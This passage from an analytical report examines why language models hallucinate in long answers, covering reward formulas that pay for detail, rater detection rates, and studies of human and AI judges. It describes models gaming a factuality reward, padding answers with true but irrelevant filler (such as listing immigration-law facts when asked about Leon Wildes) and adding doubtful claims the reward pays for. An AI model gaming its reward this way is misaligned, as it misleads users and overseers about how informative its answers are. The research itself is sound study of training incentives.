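Shorter answers can explain almost all of the Llama model's gain in clean answers. It made 8.6 claims per answer instead of 19.4, which would raise the share of clean answers to about 50% with no improvement in precision. The actual share was 51.2%. Coverage fell by more than half, from 0.364 to 0.163. For Qwen, fewer claims explain a little over half of the gain. A reward for strict accuracy can therefore appear to work mainly because the model answers less fully.

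The small bonus for detail kept Qwen's answers long but not the Llama model's. Increasing the number of supported sentences from 16 to 25 adds only 0.04 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point.

Rewarding support and coverage together worked better. Trained on support, coverage and preference, Qwen made 56% more claims than before training and still produced more clean answers. The Llama model trained on support and coverage had nearly the same share of clean answers as the one trained on support alone, but made twice as many claims and had almost three times the coverage. In this experiment, rewarding detail increased errors when the reward ignored unsupported claims, but when the reward took those claims into account, a model could learn to include more of the requested information and write more clean answers.

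Because *G* is all or nothing, these mixed rewards don't penalize an answer that already contains one unsupported sentence for adding ten more, and the additions may increase its coverage. Both models were also small, so the effects could differ in larger ones.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. This training does not directly reward detailed prose, so these models help test whether rewarding detail can explain factual errors more generally.

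Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with similar models that do not reason first. They used six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, and VeriScore checked the claims:

| Model | Precision | True claims | Estimated errors | Win rate against its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 20 | |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 43 | 68.0% |
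| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 25 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 32 | 55.0% |

The error counts are estimates. Dividing the number of true claims by the precision on each set gives the total number of claims, and subtracting the true claims gives the number of errors. These estimates are probably too high, since the same method gives about 27 errors for Llama 3.1 8B, while the paper reports 22.

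QwQ's results partly fit the explanation that rewarding detail causes errors. It made more true claims than Qwen 2.5 and many more false ones. By these estimates, about 60% of its extra errors come from making more claims, and the rest from a higher error rate. On biographies, it made about 30 more claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 but less than one more supported claim, so it apparently kept adding claims well after it had run out of facts.

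DeepSeek-R1 does not fit this pattern. It made fewer true claims and had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 on all six sets. It may have made slightly more claims in total, but that would explain only about a quarter of its extra errors.

GPT-4o, whose judgments determined the win rates, preferred DeepSeek-R1's biographies to DeepSeek-V3's 60.3% of the time, although R1's contained fewer true claims (19.0 compared with 24.0) and were less accurate. AI judges do not always reward detail, and a model can evidently raise its win rate in ways that neither inform the reader nor reduce errors.

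Short questions provide stronger evidence for other causes, because they leave little room for extra detail. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher error rates in reasoning models on three tests, one of which only requires the model to judge candidate answers. The paper also examined 200 questions from that test that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not. Most of the errors came from wrong steps in the reasoning. The paper hypothesizes that these errors arise because training rewards a correct final answer without checking the steps that lead to it.

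Reasoning does not always have this effect. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that long chains of thought help some reasoning models answer factual questions but do not help other models. The difference probably comes from how developers trained them.

A model can also make more claims by attempting more questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the open model gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA, a test of short questions, with different amounts of reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, 95.0% of its new hallucinations were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Longer reasoning can also reduce errors. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided a hallucination by reasoning for longer, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

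### What developers report

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that o3 "tends to make more claims overall." The tests behind this remark ask short questions, so the number of claims depends mainly on how many questions the model attempts. On SimpleQA, OpenAI recorded 49% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for o3, compared with 47% and 44% for o1.

If these figures are shares of all questions, o3 answered every question and o1 answered 91%. About 4 of the 7 additional points in o3's hallucination rate would then come from attempting more questions, and the other 3 from a slightly higher error rate per attempt. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. The card doesn't link the result to a reward for detail and has no evidence about longer answers.

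OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is more useful because it covers full answers to prompts like those that ChatGPT users send. A language model with web access checked the claims, and people who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. The card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the number of correct claims, from which the number of errors follows:

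| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Implied errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made about 0.8 fewer errors per answer than o3. Only about a fifth of this reduction came from making fewer claims, and most of it came from getting a larger share of claims right. The main version of GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4o, and over 40% of that improvement came from making fewer claims. It also made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so it reduced errors partly by giving less information.

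These figures show that a newer model can be much more accurate and almost as informative. They don't show which part of the training was responsible, because OpenAI changed many things between the two generations. ChatGPT could also search the web in this test, so it could find support for additional claims more easily than a model answering from memory.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

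The card does not give the number of claims, so it can only be estimated roughly. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that the error rate fell by 23%, and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 15% to 25% more claims to produce this result, depending on how many answers contained errors to begin with. By this estimate, the additional claims cancelled most of the benefit of greater accuracy, and an answer was about as likely as before to contain an error.

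OpenAI has also begun to correct for length in some of its tests. HealthBench grades medical answers against lists of criteria, much like Wang and colleagues' checklists, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and added points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest score of five GPT-5 models before this adjustment and the lowest after it. The adjustment applies to test scores, but OpenAI does not say in the card whether it made a similar change to the rewards used in training.

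OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations flagged by users. It measures how often an answer contains any error and how often the model repeats the flagged error. Neither measure counts claims, so the improvement could come from more reliable claims or from fewer claims. Answer length offers a partial check. On HealthBench, Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters and Sol's 1,764, so Astra does not seem to have become more accurate by writing less, though health questions may not represent the flagged conversations.

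## Whether the taste for detail is separate from the inability to check

Rewards that favour full answers and ignore truth lead models to make more false claims. Human raters do care about truth, and they mark down errors they notice. If they prefer flawed answers only because they miss the flaws, their taste for detail would do no harm once they noticed every error. It would still do harm if they knowingly accept some mistakes in return for a fuller answer.

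### A small model of the incentive

In the toy calculation used earlier, a claim that passes as true earns *b* points and one caught as false costs *c*. With a detection rate of *d*, a claim that has probability *p* of being true brings an average gain of

$$pb + (1-p)\big[(1-d)\,b - d\,c\big] = b - (1-p)\,d\,(b+c)$$

The gain is positive whenever the claim's risk of being false stays below a cut-off:

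$$1-p < \frac{b}{d\,(b+c)}$$

As an illustration, take a model with 20 candidate claims about Elna Brandvik. Their chances of being true are 96%, 92%, 88% and so on, down to 20%. With *b* set at 1, the model includes every claim that pays:

| Penalty *c* | Detection rate *d* | Highest risk that pays | Claims made | Expected true claims | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 2 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
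| 3 | 100% | 25% | 6 | 5.16 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 20% | 50% | 12 | 8.88 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 20% | any | 20 | 11.60 | 8.40 |

In the last row, the rater misses four out of five false claims and deducts only three points for each one caught, so including even a claim with a 20% chance of being true raises the expected score. Raising detection to 100% at the same penalty removes 7.56 of the 8.4 errors, so those were caused by failed checking. The other 0.84 come from the preference for detail itself, because the points for detail still outweigh a risk of up to 25% that a claim is false, even when the rater catches every error.

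Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 and leaving detection at 20% would remove 5.28 errors, or 63%, so the errors can't be divided into 90% caused by failed checking and 10% caused by the preference. The 90% and the 63% add up to more than 100% because the cut-off depends on *d* multiplied by (*b* + *c*), so a change in one factor can substitute for a change in the other. For example, a rater who catches a fifth of false claims and deducts 49 points for each one caught creates the same incentive as a rater who catches them all and deducts nine.

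The reward for detail is still necessary in every row. If *b* is zero, no claim that might be caught as false is worth making, and the model has no reason to add anything, even when checking is poor.

The errors that survive full detection aren't always a fault, either. The second row has about three more true claims than the first, but also 0.72 more errors. Someone collecting leads to follow up might accept the extra errors in exchange for the extra information, but a patient reading about drug doses should not.

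Real raters also mark some true claims as false. If they do so at a rate *f*, a claim pays only when

$$(1-p)\,d + p f < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

With a detection rate of 20%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a penalty of 9, no claim raises the model's expected reward, even one with a 99% chance of being true. A harsh but careless rater therefore trains the model to say very little. When the false alarm rate *f* equals the detection rate *d*, the rater can't tell true claims from false ones. The condition then no longer depends on *p*, so the reward doesn't favour the claims the model is surest of.

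### Raters who know more still want detail

If people liked detail only because they could not judge truth, experts should like it less. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare answers and explain their choices. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, using documents the system had retrieved.

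Experts gave completeness as the deciding factor in 12 explanations, and crowd workers did so in 6. Experts also mentioned factual accuracy more often, in 36 explanations compared with 20. Crowd workers gave more weight to conciseness and specific details, both of which a person can judge without knowing the subject.

So knowledge seems to change the kind of detail that people reward. Experts notice when an answer leaves out a cause of baldness, while other people notice whether it includes specific details. But the evidence is thin, because a difference of 12 to 6 could easily be chance in samples of 50, and the two groups answered different questions. The reasons people give may also differ from what drives their choices, since WebGPT's raters praised conciseness but chose the longer answer slightly more often than not.

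Wu and Aji ran a more controlled test in 2023. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in versions of about 100 words and 50 words. Some versions were correct, while others contained one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major errors. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers, GPT-4, Claude-1 (an early Anthropic model) and 20 people with at least a master's degree. These 20 are called experts in the paper, though they weren't experts in the subjects of the questions.

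The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A gap between two ratings translates into an expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Applied to the published ratings, the formula gives these shares for the first answer in each pair:

| Comparison | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
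| Correct and long v. correct and short | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| One minor error, long v. correct and short | 65% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| Three minor errors, long v. correct and short | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Three major errors, long v. correct and short | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Correct and long v. three major errors, long | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |

The last row measures how well each judge notices and penalizes major errors when answers are equally long. The experts did far better than the crowd, and GPT-4 did best of all. But the first row shows that the judges who were better at this did not have a weaker preference for longer answers. The crowd and the experts had equally strong preferences, and GPT-4 had the strongest of the four judges. Better detection changed which errors a long answer could contain and still be preferred, but it did not remove the basic advantage of length.

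GPT-4's choices are the clearest case of a preference for detail that does not depend on missing the errors. The published ratings imply that it would pick the long answer with three minor errors over the short correct one about 65% of the time. Its written explanations show that it sometimes identified major errors in an answer and still chose that answer over a short correct one.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Wu and Aji's instructions listed "level of detail" among the criteria, so the judges were partly doing what they were asked. GPT-4 was judging text it had written. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, spending about two minutes on each, and the human ratings are close together because people often declared a tie. A correct 100-word answer may also be more useful than a correct 50-word one.

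Wu and Aji then asked for separate scores on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This is a rough way to diagnose a judge, because a separate accuracy score should reveal errors that the judge notices but gives too little weight, and won't help if the judge can't detect them. GPT-4's assessments improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, while the crowd's did not. This suggests that GPT-4 had been giving errors too little weight and that the crowd had been failing to detect them.

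A later study of AI judges suggests the same. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o compared long factual answers under several standard prompts, and its agreement with the correct verdict ranged from 63% to 78%. The setups differed only in the prompt and the method of extracting the verdict. Some of the 15-point gap may reflect a closer search for errors rather than a change in priorities. Adding a fact-checking tool improved every judge tested, so the ability to detect errors also mattered.

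### Votes from people who could open the sources

Two public voting sites let us compare ordinary users with researchers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where models answer questions about scientific literature with citations. Its first votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. *Search Arena* collected votes from the general public.

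In *Search Arena*, the public rewarded irrelevant citations (weight 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers on SciArena evidently noticed whether a citation fitted the claim, since supporting citations had a weight of 0.155 while irrelevant or contradicting ones counted against an answer (−0.154).

The researchers who vote on SciArena also gave length less weight, 0.141 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena and 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. If the sites scale length the same way, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 54% of the time among researchers and 58% among Search Arena's users. This fits the idea that much of the reward for length comes from people who can't check the answers. But SciArena strips out lists and bold text, which tend to accompany long answers, and its questions are different,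 so the voters' expertise can't explain all of the difference.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reanalyzed the SciArena votes to separate the effect of length from that of content. It estimated how much of each answer had no counterpart in the other one. With that amount held fixed, an extra standard deviation of length lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An extra standard deviation of unique content raised it by 4.2 points. Raters with access to the sources seem to have rewarded additional content rather than additional words, which is consistent with a genuine taste for information.

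The same paper's second dataset, ResearchQA, gave the opposite result. An additional standard deviation of length added 21.4 points, and unique content had no significant effect, although the raters, 31 PhD-level annotators, again had access to the sources. This dataset has only 169 pairs, all comparing the same two models. If one model usually wrote more, the figure for length also includes any preference for that model's other qualities.

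Researchers also say they want detail. SciArena's operators examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the site's top-ranked model, and found that o3's strengths included fuller explanations of the cited papers and wider coverage. Among 100 disappointing answers, lack of detail was one of the five common failings, along with claims that conflicted with the cited papers.

Even so, experts' ratings might not produce many false claims. A rater can want more information and still penalize errors enough that guessing lowers the expected rating, as in the first row of the model. The votes show that *b* stays above zero when people can check, but not how large the penalty is for a single wrong date in an otherwise good answer.

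### Errors that nobody notices

The case for blaming failed checking starts with the small effect that factual accuracy has on people's impressions. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 model outputs and another group score the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

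That low weight could mean that the people who gave overall scores saw the errors and did not mind them, or that they never saw them. A regression cannot distinguish between the two. The heavy penalty for refusing makes the problem worse in either case. The small model has no penalty for leaving a claim out, but if declining to answer is penalized more than a factual error, an AI model should guess even when it is probably wrong.

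A June 2025 experiment separates the two explanations much better. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one answer about gardening, physics or medicine for at least 30 seconds. Half the versions were wrong in their main point. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Participants rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the incorrect ones 3.63.

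The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked again how much people trusted the chatbot. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen trust rating for a correct answer would have been higher than one for an incorrect answer 52% of the time before the reveal and 91% of the time afterwards. These people cared a great deal about whether the answer was right but couldn't judge that themselves.

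The result is strong evidence that when an answer is wrong at its core, the main problem is that people don't notice the error, not that they don't care about it. It is less informative about long answers, in which the typical error is a side detail, because people might forgive one false claim out of thirty much more readily than a dangerous dose. The reveal also told participants what to base their second rating on.

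In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions while seeing a language model's answer, with no sources or explanation. They were right 67.2% of the time when the language model was right and 21.8% when it was wrong. The second figure is close to the 20% detection rate used in the last two rows of the model. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so it is closer to a worst case than an average. People also spent less time on the wrong answers (0.89 minutes compared with 1.05), probably because those seemed more plausible.

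Notes that disclose an answer's weaknesses change which answer people trust. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one built from relevant documents and the other from partly relevant documents or from the model's memory alone. Workers said which answer they trusted more, first without notes and then with truthful notes about sourcing, support for each statement or missing aspects of the topic. They chose the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 judgments without the notes and in 165 with them.

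This is the most direct sign that helping people detect unreliable answers can reverse their preference, but it leaves much unexplained. Even with the notes, 135 judgments did not favour the more reliable answer, and workers' comments often praised the weaker one as clearer or more practical. The taste for those qualities seems to persist after disclosure. The study was also small, with 21 participants, six of whom supplied 60% of the judgments. An answer without sources isn't necessarily false, and asking people the same question again right after a warning encourages them to change their minds.

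An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), marked parts of an answer with factuality scores. People who had first thought the answer accurate trusted it less after seeing the scores, particularly when the scores covered individual phrases. Readers of long answers need phrase-level scores because usually only one phrase among many is wrong.

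### What search tools add

Raters still misjudge many sentences even when they can search the web without limit. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people research individual sentences from Google's Gemini online and judge whether they were accurate. Their verdicts matched those of carefully selected raters 75.1% of the time, while an AI checker with its own search tool reached 87.7%. In a later round, the pool of participants, by then more practised, reached 82.7%. These figures count true and false sentences together, so they don't measure how often people caught errors.

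Raters in the first round judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, checking two answers of 20 sentences each would take more than an hour and a half. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of under two minutes to choose between two whole documents. Full checking by hand is therefore possible but rare, even leaving cost aside. A taste for detail may be harmless if raters can check the answers, but that offers little comfort if they rarely do.

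Some forms of AI assistance can help people detect errors. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help on the 280 sentences about which the AI checker was least confident. Showing search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the checker had judged correctly, without lowering it on sentences the checker had misjudged. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% on the correctly judged sentences but significantly reduced it on the misjudged ones, because people repeated the checker's mistakes. Once raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full package with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

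*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same danger in a different task. Participants used the full article, three retrieved passages or an AI explanation to check facts that an AI had extracted from news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Retrieved passages made them faster with little loss of accuracy, while AI explanations made them less likely to catch errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that misplaced reliance was worse for complex answers, such as a summary of the main finding, than for simple ones, such as a location. If that holds more widely, people catch a smaller share of errors as answers become more detailed.

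### Detail as a sign of accuracy

People might also reward detail because they take it as evidence that an answer is true. They would then be using detail in place of checking, rather than valuing the extra information for itself or simply failing to check.

Adding detail to a statement can make it seem more likely, even though it can only make it less likely. In their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The second option seemed more probable because the added detail fit Linda's description. Similarly, a biography that mentions a plausible prize can seem more likely to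 be true than one that doesn't.

Bell and Loftus found a related effect in mock trials (*Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, 1989). Trivial details in an eyewitness's testimony influenced judgments of guilt even when they had nothing to do with the culprit. It is reasonable to treat detail as a sign of reliability in people, because someone who remembers what was on the shop counter was probably paying attention. Detail is a much weaker sign in a language model, which can produce an exact date as easily when it is guessing as when it knows.

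Recent work with AI answers is consistent with this account. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how strongly they believed various statements before and after reading an AI response. More detailed responses, with more facts, statistics and citations, multiplied the odds that people would switch sides by about 2.4. But in the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so people were right to follow the more detailed answer. The experiment could not show whether false details persuade as well as true ones. It also couldn't separate the effect of facts from that of citations, because the more detailed responses had more of both.

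Comments from Łajewska and Balog's participants suggest that specific examples often raised trust, whether or not the examples were factual.

Programmers have described the same effect in their own mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from the forum Stack Overflow. The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though they could search the web and all of them ran code from at least one answer. Seven attributed this to explanations that were logical, comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors.

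These answers came from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and people can be wrong about why they were fooled. The participants also didn't choose answers only for their thoroughness. They preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct, and ten named correctness as a main reason for their choices. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

A confident tone can mislead raters in much the same way. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or assertively, then compared crowd workers' error marks with their own careful annotations. The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores of any style, so training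 on those scores would steer a model away from the answers with the fewest false claims.

If raters take detail as a sign of accuracy, the small model must change, because *d* now depends on the answer. Suppose a rater reading a plain answer is alert enough to catch 40% of false claims, but a detailed answer lowers this to 20%. With a penalty of 3, the number of claims worth including rises from 15 to 20, and the expected errors rise from 4.8 to 8.4. The appeal of detail and the failure to check would then overlap.

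Readers may also check longer answers less because there is more to read, and they can't catch a false claim in a paragraph they skip. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chatbots, participants more often scanned longer answers for relevant parts instead of reading them through. When asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

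There is also evidence against this account. In the PRISM data, where Chen and colleagues found that length was the feature most closely linked to ratings, the density of names and numbers was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed. The inference is also sometimes right. In their own annotations, Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in more complex language, a difference the crowdworkers did not notice.

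Telling people which claims are true, as Warren and colleagues did in their experiment, could show whether people like detail for itself or only as a sign of accuracy. Detail should lose its appeal after the reveal if people like it only as evidence of truth, but not if they like the information itself. Warren and colleagues found that labels for confidence and sources affected trust only until the reveal, as expected if people used them only as signs of accuracy. They did not vary the amount of detail. The closest result on detail concerns an AI judge rather than people. GPT-4 preferred long answers whose errors it had already identified.

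### Guidelines that put truth before completeness

The instructions that developers give raters can affect both how heavily raters weigh errors and whether they detect them. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to put helpfulness before truthfulness when they produced training data. Many protocols give less guidance. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* notes that they tend to leave the criteria open, particularly for expert raters, with the expectation that the reward model will infer them.

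A truth-first guideline would reverse InstructGPT's order. The rater would look for false claims in both answers and choose the one with fewer, using completeness only to break ties. In the small model, this means making *c* so large compared with *b* that no amount of extra detail can outweigh an error the rater has found.

Such a rule is only as good as the search for errors. A longer answer with *k* false claims looks clean to a rater with probability

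$$(1-d)^k$$

Suppose a long answer with two false claims competes with a shorter answer that has no errors. If the rater has a 20% chance of catching each false claim, they will miss both 64% of the time and then prefer the long answer because it is more complete. If the chance is 60%, this happens 16% of the time. A guideline that puts truth ahead of detail removes the rater's willingness to trade one for the other, but a rater who follows it will still reward most of the errors they don't notice.

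Scoring truth and completeness separately is a milder version of the same idea. Separate scores helped GPT-4 but not Wu and Aji's crowd workers, and results from Hosking and colleagues suggest one reason. In their study, raters sometimes saw an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch did not change whether the answer's facts were correct, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms, yet raters marked the answer as less factual. Their general impression of its quality affected their score for truth. The same effect could raise the truth score of a full and polished answer.

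Raters therefore need evidence as well as a rule. Jain and colleagues' results favour showing quoted sources without a verdict, at least for raters with little practice. The citations paper similarly recommends clear rubrics and tools that show the relevant passages. Guidelines should also specify how to rate claims that raters can neither confirm nor refute. Treating all such claims as false raises the false alarm rate, and a heavy penalty then teaches the model to leave out true but obscure facts along with invented ones.

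## What happens when every claim is checked before it is rewarded

Having people check every claim during training would be expensive. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. At $4 an answer, human checks for that one run would have cost more than $60,000. They used software to check the claims instead, and their experiment is the closest available test of what happens when a rater misses few errors.

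The checker, VeriScore, misses few false claims. It caught about 93% of them in the earlier example based on Amatya and colleagues' audit. Its weakness is that it also rejects many true claims.

### Precision, detail and relevance

The reward that Chen and colleagues published in August 2025, and revised in July 2026, has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so an answer without claims scores zero. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds 0.65λ, while going from 40 to 50 adds 0.22λ.

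The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. The untrained model writes its own answer and then judges whether the new answer is better than its own. *w* is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The weight μ was 0.1 or zero, and λ was 0.1, 0.01 or zero. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 whatever it contains.

The three versions of Elna Brandvik's invented biography show how much λ matters. Leaving out the relevance term, they score:

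| Version | Supported claims | All claims | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| As written | 8 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Longer | 14 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Without a reward for detail, the single safe sentence clearly scores highest. With λ at 0.1, the three versions score almost the same, although the longest has six unsupported claims and the shortest has none.

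The formula also determines when a doubtful claim is worth adding. If λ is zero and the claim has probability *p* of being true, adding it raises the expected first term when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

To raise the reward, a claim therefore only has to be more reliable than the rest of the answer. If 29 of 40 claims have support, the cut-off is 71%. In a biography of an obscure person where 5 of 20 claims have support, the cut-off is 24%, so adding a claim that is probably false can still raise the reward. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers the 71% cut-off to 62%. Perfect checking would not change this, because the formula trades some risk of error for more detail.

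### The effect of paying for detail

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 prompts, then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages per answer over six sets of factual questions. A claim is counted as "false" if VeriScore found no support for it, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

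| Reward | True claims | False claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

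The most informative comparison is between the fourth row and the last. Adding a detail reward with a weight of 0.1 to the rewards for precision and relevance produced 15.2 more true claims and 6.2 more false ones. False claims earned nothing in either run, and each one lowered the precision reward, but errors still rose because the model made 21 more claims at nearly the same error rate. The additional claims account for 5.8 of the 6.2 extra errors, and a slightly higher error rate accounts for the other 0.4. Because VeriScore marks some true claims as false, the true increase in errors may be closer to four or five.

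This supports the view that rewarding detail causes errors even when a checker catches nearly all of them. Yet training that included claim checking reduced errors overall. Even the model with the largest reward for detail made five fewer false claims per answer than the untrained model, and 88% more true ones.

The added errors may also be acceptable, since about 71% of the extra claims had support, giving a reader roughly five true claims for every two false ones. However, the win rate judged by GPT-4o fell from 54.4% to 45.7%. Training still favored the extra claims because, under the reward formula, fifteen more supported claims add about 0.04. The lower precision subtracts only about 0.01, and the lower win rate subtracts another 0.01 if the training judge agreed with GPT-4o.

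A separate experiment found a very similar tradeoff. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model once with a factuality reward based on FActScore and once with an added reward for the number of claims. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, the added reward raised recall (supported claims as a share of a 64-claim target) from 41% to 65% and lowered precision (the share of claims that were supported) from 78.0% to 75.7%. This implies about 16 more true claims per answer and 6 more false ones. About four fifths of the extra errors would come from making more claims, and the rest from the lower precision. These counts are estimates because recall ignores supported claims beyond the 64th. In this case the win rate rose from 30% to 70%, probably because the model trained on factuality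 alone gave answers with very little detail.

### True claims that do not answer the question

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details about his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored as detailed and precise on VeriScore but contained almost nothing about Wildes. The facts about immigration law were filler claims, which are true but do not help answer the question.

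The table shows that adding a small reward for detail to the reward for precision raised precision by nearly five points, although more detail would be expected to lower it. The model made 8.3 more true claims and only 0.4 more false ones, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was padding its answers with general statements that were correct but less relevant, which may explain the rise in precision.

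When the reward also included relevance, the same small weight on detail added 3.8 true claims and 2.0 false ones. Differences of one or two claims could be chance, but the pattern makes sense because a model can safely add detail with general statements, and if it has to stay on the subject, it must use facts it knows less well.

Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both the benefit and the drawback. The untrained model invented a founder, an exact founding date in April 1738 and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out the founder and the figure, and added the street address. But it wrote that the hospital had changed over the years, "adapting to the needs of the city", which is hard to get wrong but tells the reader very little.

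Amatya and colleagues found more extreme cases when they trained a model on this reward without the relevance term. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

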